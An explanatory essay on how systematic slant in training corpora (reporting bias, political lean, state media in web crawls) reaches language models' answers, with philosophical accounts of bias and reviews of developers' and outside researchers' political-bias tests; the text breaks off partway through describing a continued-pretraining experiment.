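# How an AI should reason about possible systematic bias in its own training corpus

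## How a model learns from text, and where slant can enter

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. It gets most of its information about the world from its training corpus, a very large collection of documents. The writers of a whole language, culture or period can share a mistaken or one-sided picture of something, and a model that learns from their documents can pick up that picture along with the facts. *Slant* here means that many documents in a body of text depart from a stated standard in the same direction. It is hard for a model to allow for slant in its own corpus, because most of the knowledge it could use to check the corpus came from the corpus too. How hard this is depends partly on how these systems learn.

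### From documents to answers

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text. Software cuts every document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. Given the opening of a passage, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this across trillions of tokens.

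Training lowers the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose that 70% of the passages raising some question continue with one answer and 30% with another, and that nothing else in the passages separates the two groups. The average loss is then lowest when the model gives the answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The loss doesn't depend on which answer is true. The model still learns a good deal that is true, because writers often get things right. For example, most people who write down the boiling point of water write the correct one.

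Pretraining gives a model tendencies more than a store of sentences. A model that gives "Canberra" a high probability after "The capital of Australia is" will tend to write "Canberra" when someone asks for the capital. Developers call the model at this stage a base model.

*Post-training* then shapes how the model answers. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) describes the training stages of Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. Its developers used 90% of the pretraining computation on a broad collection of web text and the remaining 10% on a smaller, more carefully filtered one. They began post-training with example dialogues, on which the model still learned by predicting the next token. They then trained it on pairs of answers to favour the preferred answer in each pair. The broad web collection takes up about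 4 terabytes, the dialogues 3 gigabytes and the answer pairs less than 1 gigabyte. Because post-training uses so little text, it mostly changes what a model does with the information it already has, including whether it answers, in what tone, and with how much hedging.

Many systems add *retrieval*, in which a search program finds documents that resemble the user's question and adds them to the model's input. The model writes its answer from the question and the documents, and its parameters don't change. Retrieval can supply news that the corpus lacks and passages that a reader can check, but the documents often come from the same web as the corpus. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, asked four models from 2024 which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. When the search program supplied articles from a claimant country's state media,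 the answers shifted toward that country's claim. The study did not test newer models, whose answers may shift less.

Pretraining usually gives the model only a document's text, perhaps with a byline, though the corpus may store each page's web address in a separate field. The model therefore has to infer the document's *provenance* (its author, publisher, date and purpose, and the texts it copies) from the prose. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) give an example in *MAPLE*. A model asked when the school year starts will answer September, which is right for the United States but wrong for Australia and Japan. The model has probably been trained on the other dates too, without learning which country each applies to. Mukherjee and colleagues pretrained small models on articles that began with their web address, country and continent, and compared them with models trained on the same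 articles without these labels. Both kinds of model were told the relevant country when they were questioned. At the larger model size, the share of paired questions on which the model shifted toward the right answer for each of two countries was 21.4% without the labels and 24.1% with them.

That is a modest gain, and such labels may give the model less information than they seem to. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that replacing the web addresses with random strings worked just as well. The strings apparently helped by showing which documents belonged together, even though they didn't indicate who had published them.

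### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Say that 10,000 people attend a rally and a hundred reporters each estimate the crowd independently. A typical reporter is off by 2,000, some too high and some too low. The average of the hundred estimates will typically be off by only about 200, because the mistakes tend to cancel. This is *random error*. Now let all hundred reporters copy the organisers' figure of 15,000. The average is off by 5,000, and it would still be off by 5,000 with a million reporters. This is *shared error*, and it is why a larger corpus does not by itself cure slant: more text of the same kind shrinks the random part and leaves the shared part where it was. (Real documents fall between these extremes, and the mathematics for that case comes later.)

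A second tool, the *likelihood ratio*, measures how much a piece of evidence should change a reader's belief in a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose an independent newspaper prints "good harvest" 90% of the time after a good harvest and 10% of the time after a poor one. Its report has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.10 = 9, so a reader who began at even odds that the harvest was good should move to nine to one, or 90%. If a ministry's newspaper prints the same headline 99% of the time after a good harvest and 90% after a poor one, the ratio is 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, and the same reader should move from 50% to about 52%.

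The ministry's headline may well be true, but it is weak evidence because it would probably have appeared even if it were false. In a corpus without source information, the two headlines can be identical.

### What a developer inherits

Some slant is in the written record before any developer collects it, beginning with who writes and in which language. A developer can give more weight to text in Bengali or Javanese, but cannot include articles that nobody has written. Wikipedia is a standard ingredient of training corpora, and *Biases in Large Language Models* (Navigli, Conia and Ross, 2023) reports that 87% of its editors are male and that over half give English as their primary language. English is the first language of about 5% of the world's people. Wikipedia articles on sport, music and places outnumber those on literature, economics and history roughly ten to one. These figures describe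 Wikipedia's editors and subjects, and Navigli and colleagues found little research on how much the make-up of the writers changes what a model says.

People also leave out what everyone knows. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) use *reporting bias* to mean the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" nearly four times as often as "breathed". Plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and over 100,000 motorcycle crashes in 2006. They attribute the gap to speakers trying to be informative and interesting, since breathing is neither. Checking facts one at a time would never reveal this distortion, because it comes from which facts people choose to write about, and every sentence can be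 accurate.

Colour is a good test of what this does to models. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) found "green banana" more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in a huge collection of books, because writers mention a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual. The researchers asked people for the usual colours of 521 objects, then asked language models of the time the same question. The models' answers were closer to the skewed text than to people's answers. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on much larger models. For objects with one typical colour, the largest GPT-3 model named it 82% of the time after seeing five worked examples, compared with 44% for a simple count of word pairs in books.

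So scale can overcome some reporting bias, even without pictures, possibly because text also conveys ordinary facts indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. A large model may be able to combine such hints.

It does not always work. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from images with captions. People seldom write in a caption how many objects a picture shows, which stands to the left, what is absent, or what happened just before. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in one collection of billions express a spatial relation in a usable way. Models were poor at these skills, and more data, larger models and captions from other languages did not produce them. Colour may be easier to learn because black looks much the same on shoes and on horses, whereas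 the scene before a game looks nothing like the scene before an exam. Asking for the missing information did help. Annotators with more demanding instructions mentioned counts and positions two to three times as often for the same pictures, so a developer who knows what is missing can pay someone to write it down.

Governments and other powerful bodies deliberately skew the written record by punishing some writing and sponsoring other writing. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and about 200,000 more from an official study app. They then searched the Chinese part of a public training dataset and found over 3.1 million documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or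 news sites, so a developer who filtered out those sites would have left most of the copied wording in place. Censorship is even harder to trace because it leaves no text to match.

Publishers' decisions can slant the available training text without anyone intending it. Li and colleagues found that the number of pages from editorially independent public media fell several-fold in English web crawls from late 2024 onward, while the number from state-controlled outlets changed far less. They attribute the drop to publishers blocking web crawlers.

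Scientific journals also select which results to publish. Suppose twenty laboratories test a drug that does nothing, using a test that gives a false positive one time in twenty. On average, one laboratory will get a positive result. If a journal publishes that trial and the other nineteen go unpublished, the only published evidence will favour the drug, and reviews, news stories and forum posts will repeat it. A model trained on all of this text will learn a false picture of the drug, even though nobody lied. A developer can add public trial registries, where researchers list studies before they know the results, but cannot recover findings that nobody wrote up.

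### What a developer chooses

No developer trains on everything it could collect. Navigli and colleagues say that developers usually favour sources with a reputation for quality, such as Wikipedia, and discard others, such as YouTube comments. This removes a lot of abuse and error, but it also leaves out people whose views and turns of phrase appear mainly in places like comment sections.

Filtering seems to affect the political slant of training data less than one might expect. Ceron and colleagues estimated the political stance of four pretraining collections on eight policy issues, including migration and the environment. Developers had built and filtered the collections differently, yet all four leaned the same way on every issue. The strength of the lean differed on some issues, such as foreign and economic policy. The shared direction suggests that the lean comes largely from the English-language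 web the collections draw on.

Developers also train models on text that earlier models wrote, which can pass on old omissions. The training set of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, includes captions written by a language model. Kamath and colleagues found the same shortages in that set as in human captions. About 1.4% of its text used a negation that was true of the picture, and 0.6% expressed an order in time. Developers decide how much model-written text to generate for training, but they have less control over the model-written pages that their crawlers collect from the web.

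### Slant that post-training adds

A model can also have a slant that its corpus does not explain. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces models' tendency to portray people as kinder than they are to the training that makes models helpful and harmless. Even when told to play antisocial characters, the models could not fully imitate less benevolent people. Other slants of this kind are political. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes biases that models pick up from society through their training data from restrictions that governments require companies to impose. Waight and colleagues similarly distinguish state media's influence on the corpus from a developer's direct interventions. Among other examples, they cite xAI's acknowledgement that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered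 it toward a particular political topic.

Slant from pretraining and slant from post-training often run in the same direction. Ceron and colleagues counted 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the pretraining collections, and found a steeper imbalance in Olmo 3's post-training data, at 6.3 to one in the dialogues and 4.5 to one in the answer pairs. But the base model already leaned left on policy questions before it was trained on any of that data. Most likely, pretraining set the direction and post-training strengthened it, though the evidence is a correlation from the only one of their three model families with public data for every stage. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) offers similar evidence on attitudes to politicians, countries and companies, which followed similar patterns in base models and in models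 after instruction training.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is the most direct way to tell whether a slant came from pretraining or post-training, but it requires access to both. Without that access, a slant in the answers could have several causes. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* lists three ways a developer's home region can matter: the choice of training data, the languages the model has to support, and the moderation rules that local law or custom requires. Users of a closed commercial model see only the combined effect of all three.

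## Biased compared with what: truth, public opinion or fair coverage

Nobody can check a claim that a corpus is biased until the person making it names a standard of comparison. For example, Ceron and colleagues counted more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in the pretraining collections they studied. That differs from an even split, but it may not differ from what English speakers believe or, where a question has a factual answer, from the truth.

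### Kelly's account of bias

Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, bases his theory in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) on this point. His central definition, quoted in the online magazine Public Discourse (2023), is that "bias involves a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness." A criminal court's standard, for example, is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. A court can fall short of that standard without bias, through faulty evidence or mistakes. But if a judge assumes defendants from one racial group are probably guilty, the mistakes form a pattern, and the court is biased.

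Bias, including bias in a training corpus, need not be anyone's fault. Kelly recounts in an excerpt in Princeton Alumni Weekly that the word comes from lawn bowls, where makers weighted one side of each ball with lead so that it would roll in a curve. In *In defense of bias* (2025), Kelly defends using the word without implying blame against a critic who considers this a misuse.

He also separates the bias of a whole from the bias of its parts. Each lawyer in a trial argues for one side, yet the verdict may be fair. Likewise, a corpus of partisan newspapers could be balanced overall. Accurate articles can also add up to a misleading whole, as with reporting bias.

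The definition may be too broad. A pupil who always makes the same slip in long division departs systematically from a standard, but few people would call the pupil biased. Kelly accepts that his account differs from everyday usage at the margins. Misleading evidence is a harder case. People who believed that the sun circles the earth were wrong, but they met the standard of fitting their beliefs to their evidence. A model that gives slanted answers because it learned faithfully from a slanted corpus is in much the same position.

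Kelly also argues that people judge bias by their own beliefs. Anyone who believes a set of claims must think that a person who rejects them all is systematically mistaken. Two people with opposed political views will therefore each judge the other biased, even if they are equally informed and equally rational. Shared biases are harder to notice. Thomas Jefferson praised George Washington's freedom from bias, but Kelly remarks that Jefferson couldn't see some of Washington's biases because he shared them. A model that judges its own corpus faces a similar problem, since it learned what is normal from that corpus.

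### Three standards and some hard cases

Most complaints about a biased corpus rely on one of three standards. *Accuracy* means that the documents' factual claims and the overall picture they give match the world. *Match with a population* means that each view appears about as often as a named group holds it. *Fair coverage* means that the documents describe people and views with similar care, in terms those people would recognise, and do not treat individuals as stereotypes.

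These standards can conflict. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, gives the example that an American nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. This is statistically true because most nurses are women, but it would still be unfair to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit.

A corpus may treat evolution as established in almost every document on the history of life. Its coverage is then lopsided, and in a country where many people reject evolution, it doesn't match public opinion either. It is still accurate, because fossils, anatomy and genetics all support evolution. Adding creationist texts until the two sides were equal would make the corpus a worse guide to biology. Creationists can fairly ask for a correct description of what they believe and why, which takes far less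 space than equal coverage.

*False balance* means giving equal space to two sides of a settled question. Suppose half the documents on smoking say it causes lung cancer and half deny it. If nothing else separates the two groups, pretraining pushes a model towards giving each answer a probability of one half. The model then learns something false about the evidence, even though the corpus is balanced.

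A corpus can leave out reasonable views on a moral question without containing any factual errors. For example, a corpus that contains only one country's view of how much adult children owe their ageing parents may match opinion in that country exactly. But reasonable people elsewhere who weigh family duty against independence differently would find their view missing. They could object to the corpus's coverage or to the population it matches, and no fact would settle either objection.

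### Why values need a choice

A developer can correct a factual slant towards the truth. If a corpus overstates a city's population, the developer can measure the error against a census, and people who disagree about politics can accept the count. If 70% of the documents on capital punishment support it, the developer could aim for 50%, for the share in a national poll, for the share worldwide, or for the share among people who have studied the arguments. Nothing in the documents determines which target is right. Some philosophers hold that moral questions have true answers, but there is no way to check those answers that both sides would accept. In practice, then, a developer who tried to correct the corpus towards the truth on capital punishment would be correcting it towards their own opinion.

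Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, object to the word "de-biasing" because it suggests an unbiased state that exists apart from any context or norm. Researchers can describe which associations a model has learned, but deciding which ones are objectionable, and what should replace them, takes moral judgement. Copying the corpus faithfully does not avoid that judgement, and models do not always copy it faithfully. In one image collection the paper mentions, cooking was over 33% more likely to involve women than men, and a model trained on it widened the gap to 68%.

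Many political questions mix facts and values. Whether immigration lowers wages is a factual question, but how to weigh wages against the needs of refugees depends on values. A model can correct the factual part of its answer towards the evidence, but it still has to decide how to handle the value judgment.

One proposal is to present the range of views. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets this as an aim for Claude models wherever empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and says Claude should be able to describe each side's views in words that side would support. But somebody has to decide what falls within the range. Few people want a defence of slavery to get equal space, but there is no formula for where to draw the line, and a model will tend to draw it where the writers in its corpus did. It will also tend to leave out views that people seldom write down.

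A developer could instead match a model's answers to the opinions of a named population. OpinionQA, a test by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, compares models' answers with opinion polls. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* reports that some of the earlier models it covered often expressed the dominant view of certain groups and underrepresented others. Polls make this standard easy to measure, but the developer still has to choose whose opinions to match, and a majority can be wrong about facts. A single answer also can't match a divided public. If 60% of people favour a policy, a model that always endorses it reflects only the majority, while one that endorses it in 60% of conversations gives users conflicting advice at random.

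Or the model could decline to take sides. Anthropic has trained Claude to discuss subjects such as abortion and gun control without offering an opinion, partly to avoid influencing people's views. But calling a question controversial is itself a judgement, and a model that stays neutral on a settled question misleads its user. A model that offers no opinion can also still favour one side through the facts it selects.

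Some researchers instead ask users whether they see a slant. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt led many models to give more neutral answers, which more users trusted. Kelly's point about perspective applies here, because people who reject a true claim will see a slant in an accurate answer.

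### What the developers' tests measure

Developers' own tests mainly measure fair coverage. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. The neutral prompt on immigration asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative one says that the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't used. A grading model scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looked for five faults:

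- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate viewpoints exist
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

OpenAI's GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than those of its earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias, while charged prompts produced a moderate amount. Strongly charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Few users ask politically slanted questions, so that figure is weak evidence of how the model answers them.

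The word "legitimate" in OpenAI's list guards against false balance, because a one-sided answer about a settled fact does not count as a fault. It also makes the score depend on which questions the grading model treats as settled.

In Anthropic's test, six models answered 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair making requests from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model would score low if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party's policy and a few bullet points for the other's. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. The comparison is imperfect because Gemini and GPT-5 ran without the standing instructions that the other models received, and Anthropic found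 that such instructions can noticeably change the results.

A model can score well on a test of symmetry by writing two equally one-sided essays, so a high score does not mean that each answer is balanced. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, the highest rate that Anthropic reported. Such a test also cannot detect false balance, because a model could pass by arguing equally well for and against the claim that smoking causes cancer. False balance matters less in disputes about values, but some of Anthropic's prompts ask what research supports a position, and the research may favour one side.

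The choice of grader matters too. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because models trained on similar text may share errors. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one merely observed that the issue was complex, while Claude rated such pairs as uneven.

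Developers have political reasons to do well on these tests. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its results as the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". Scores have since risen close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its three 5.5 models a score of 99% in October. The machine-run site could not find how many pairs that result was based on, who or what graded them, or the margin of error. In the site's own test, a grader from outside Anthropic rated two of the models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs.

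Outside researchers have used other standards. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study that compared six models' positions with those of Sweden's political parties. The models wrote over 148,000 texts on 107 issues. Most ended up near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no party, though Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. This standard is a form of matching a population, and the political middle may be different in other countries.

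The research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterms. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Neither model was simply following local opinion. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Grok's web searches often returned conservative sources, so retrieval may explain some of its choices. OpenAI objected that the results don't show how ChatGPT would answer, because the researchers had reached its model through a developer interface. The question is also rare in practice. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 0.01% of US conversations with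 Claude included requests for advice on whom or what to vote for.

An earlier version of Grok had scored 96% on Anthropic's paired prompts. The two results come from different versions, but a single model could produce both, since it could write equally good essays for both parties and still pick the same party every time someone made it choose.

### Whether some bias is unavoidable

Resnik argues that harmful bias is built into language models as developers now make them. A model that learns to predict human text also picks up the stereotypes and other habits of thought behind it. For example, "nurse" often appears near "hospital" because of what the word means, and near "she" because of how society divides up work. The model learns both associations in the same way, and Resnik contends that nothing in this training separates them. Post-training can't cleanly remove the unwanted one, because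 the usual method also penalises the model for moving too far from what it learned in pretraining. He cites work by Hofmann and colleagues on models that described African Americans in positive terms but remained prejudiced against their dialect.

Resnik's general definition of bias is 1/*D*, where *D* measures how far apart two probability distributions over outputs are: *P(o)*, before the system sees its input, and *P(o|a)*, after it sees input *a*. This definition doesn't refer to truth or fairness. A model that said school starts in September whichever country the user named would have a *D* of zero on that question, and so infinite bias. Bias in this sense can be harmless, and learning depends on it. To define harmful bias, Resnik has to add a norm about which information an answer may use, which again requires choosing a standard.

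Resnik concedes that he has no proof that models fail to learn the distinction he describes. Text offers clues to it, since people write "male nurse" but not "healthcare nurse" and argue at length about which stereotypes are unfair. A large model might learn from such clues, much as larger models learned the usual colours of objects from text that mostly mentions the unusual ones. Resnik replies that good answers would not prove that a model had learned the distinction, since it can answer well and still keep the underlying association.

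Other critics told him that his thesis was obvious, because every person and machine has some perspective. He is sympathetic, but adds that people have long experience of countering one another's biases and that engineers can change a design. Kelly's account also allows bias to differ in degree. Every model may depart from some standard, but Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored far apart on the same test of even-handedness. Even if some bias is inherent, its size and direction on a particular question can vary, and developers can measure and reduce it once they specify a standard of comparison.

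## How far training text leans, and how the lean reaches the answers

Many developers start their training corpora from Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web that held over 250 billion pages by February 2024. English made up about 42% of a release from late 2025, and Russian, the next largest language, about 6.5%. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts websites instead of pages, and puts English at 49.5% in August 2026, Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. By either count, English's share of the web is far larger than its share of the world's native speakers.

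Common Crawl acknowledges that its data have always favoured English. Since October 2024 it has been collecting addresses of pages in other languages. Its *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) reports 266 contributions from 67 people, which added over 4,700 addresses to the list its crawler starts from.

An uneven mix of languages matters for slant, even though the mix itself does not favour any party or government, because a single ministry or broadcaster can write a large share of the text in a language with few pages. The same number of articles would be a tiny share of the billions in English.

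### The political lean of English collections

To measure political lean, Ceron and colleagues drew random samples from five of the six collections they studied and used all of the smallest one. They excluded code, mathematics and text in languages other than English, which left between 145,000 and 474,000 documents per collection. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and the researchers used one model's label when the two labels differed.

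| Collection | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example dialogues | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
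| Answer pairs | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

At least 93% of the documents in every collection were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. The ratios also reflect both what people write about and which side they take. Left-leaning documents were more often about minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones about taxation, Christianity and gun laws.

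The classifier made a fair number of mistakes. On 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled, it found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. It did better on 145 political documents from Dolma 3, where it found 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones. Since it missed a larger share of the left-leaning documents in both tests, the true imbalance may be larger than the table shows.

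False positives could bias the estimate the other way. The classifier labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as political. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, since it labelled only about 6% of Dolma 3 as political. But neutral pages are so common that mislabelling even 1% of them would account for about a sixth of that 6%. Ceron and colleagues therefore made a second estimate without the classifier. They looked up the leanings of the news outlets whose articles appear in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb, and again found more from the left. The direction of the lean is therefore better supported than its exact size.

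### What a correlation over eight policies can show

Ceron and colleagues then compared the text with the models' answers on eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter limits on migration. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, marked which documents supported or opposed each policy. A collection's stance on a policy is (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*), where *S* is the number of supporting documents and *O* is the number of opposing ones. For example, 60 supporting and 40 opposing documents give a stance of 0.2. In a test on 200 documents, an average of 77% of the positions that GPT-5.4 mini reported were right, ranging from 69% on law and order to 85% on the environment.

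The models responded to 239 statements from European voting guides, which help people find the party closest to their views. One statement proposed free childcare on at least three days a week. The researchers worded each statement six ways, put each wording into twelve prompts, and sampled 30 answers to each combination. The resulting 2,160 answers per statement were enough to distinguish a consistent stance from an effect of phrasing.

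The correlation coefficient *r* is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Across seven pairings of a model with its training data, *r* averaged 0.88, ranging from 0.66 for Pythia and the Pile to 0.96 for Olmo 3 after training on the dialogues.

Eight points leave a wide margin of error. Falcon 2 had an *r* of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98, so the true relation could be moderate or nearly perfect. Pythia gave many invalid answers, and its interval includes zero. Five of the seven results come from versions of Olmo 3, so the seven are not independent confirmations. Writers who want more welfare spending also often want more environmental protection, so the eight policies carry less information than eight unrelated questions would.

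The coefficient also doesn't measure how strong a lean is. It stays the same if all of a model's scores double or all shift by the same amount, so a model could be far more partisan than its corpus and still have an *r* of 1.

It is also hard to tell from these figures whether a model took its stances from its own corpus, because the stances of the four pretraining collections correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates at *a* = 0.88 with its own collection, and that collection correlates at *b* = 0.96 with another, then the model's correlation with the other collection must be at least *ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)), or 0.71, even if the model was never trained on it. The figures would look much the same if all these models had only absorbed the common habits of English writing online.

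Olmo 3's base model already correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with its pretraining text, further evidence that its lean did not begin in post-training. But Ceron and colleagues claim only an association. To show that text causes a lean, researchers have to change the text and see whether the answers change.

### State media in web crawls

Government media are easier to trace than partisan documents, which have many authors, few of whom coordinate, because government media have a sponsor with a definite interest. Li and colleagues searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public pretraining datasets, for 1,183 web addresses of state-funded or state-run outlets. They found 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages, or 58 million after excluding pages repeated across crawls.

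Editorially controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT, supplied 39% of English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Independent outlets, such as the BBC, supplied the rest. The controlled share rose mainly because independent outlets declined. State media as a whole shrank from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying each group's share by these totals shows that controlled outlets grew from about 0.14% of all English pages to about 0.18%, while independent outlets fell from about 0.22% to about 0.01%.

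Most of the change since 2013 is a loss of independent reporting, which happened mainly as crawlers were blocked from late 2024. An earlier shift, in 2016, came from controlled outlets, whose pages more than doubled while those from independent outlets held steady.

The exact percentages depend on which year's outlet labels are used. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%. One reason for the difference is that the 2025 list reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, as controlled. "Controlled" therefore describes an outlet's relation to its government, and two controlled outlets may lean in opposite directions.

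A share of 0.19% could still matter, because the total includes everything on the English web, even shopping pages and recipes. An answer about a border dispute draws on a much smaller body of text, in which state media probably have a larger share. Li and colleagues did not calculate state media's share of news.

State media's overall share of pages is already large in smaller languages. State media wrote 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and government-controlled outlets supplied 58.5% of those, or about one Uyghur page in ten. State media's share was 8.3% for Turkmen and 7.8% for Belarusian. A high share does not always mean government control, since independent broadcasters wrote all the state media pages in Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, and in Māori, where the shares were 7.7% and 6.8%. The share was only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese because those languages have so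 much other text.

Governments also differ in how much they publish for foreigners. Li and colleagues compared English-language articles from government-controlled outlets, 215,984 from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. They grouped the facts in these articles into 1,476 topics, and more than 1,100 of those topics contained facts only from the Russian side. On Crimea, a Russian outlet wrote that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia had annexed it. In a training corpus made up only of these articles, the Russian wording would be far more common.

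Li and colleagues ran a retrieval experiment on disputed territories, asking 720 questions in English and in the claimants' languages. In one condition, the search program supplied only articles from the country whose language the question was in. In another, it searched all the claimants' state media together.

The one-country searches made answers differ more from language to language, especially when the articles were in English. One measure compared a model's accuracy in the controlling country's language with its accuracy in the other claimants' languages. For two of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, the relative difference exceeded 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that articles written for foreigners are more one-sided, or that models are more likely to adopt a claim written in English, but they did not separate the two effects.

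Pooling the claimants' media made answers more consistent across languages but produced the lowest accuracy. The test measured accuracy as agreement with Wikipedia, so it favoured searches of Wikipedia itself. Those searches improved the score in seven of eight settings, while state media lowered it in eight of sixteen and raised it in two. Whether retrieval corrects a slant or adds one depends largely on what the search program can find.

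### Following one government's text into the answers

Counting pages does not show that they change what a model writes. Waight and colleagues tried to trace Chinese state media from the web to the user in six studies. They mainly tested American models. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune that regulators and researchers had mostly worried about Chinese ones such as DeepSeek.

In the first study, researchers searched CulturaX, an open training collection, and found 3.1 million documents that share long runs of words with official articles. These documents make up 1.64% of the collection's Chinese part. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the cut-off and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

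Matches were most concentrated in the political subjects that the government controls most tightly. Between 3% and 24% of documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions matched official articles, while documents about football or the weather stayed close to the overall rate. That overall rate is about eight times the share of Chinese pages that Li and colleagues found on state media sites. The two teams searched different collections, but a gap is expected because most of the copied wording is on other websites. Most matching documents share only some passages with the official articles, and much of the shared text is stock political language.

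CulturaX is public, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their corpora secret. To find out whether commercial models had seen the same text, Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media and about as many from the rest of the Chinese web. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether they could supply the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases nearly word for word, at least as high a share as for the ordinary phrases.

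By the researchers' measure of predictability, the state media phrases were harder to guess than the ordinary ones, so the models probably did not complete them just because they were formulaic. The test is good evidence that commercial developers trained on this wording. It does not show how much of it they used, or whether the models learned it from official articles or from critics quoting them.

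The next study, an experiment, comes closest to showing cause and effect. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model with very little Chinese in its pretraining data, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one copy on scripted news and a second on unscripted news from state-controlled papers, matched by topic and date. They trained a third on general Chinese web text after removing the state media matches. They then gave all of the copies the same English post-training.

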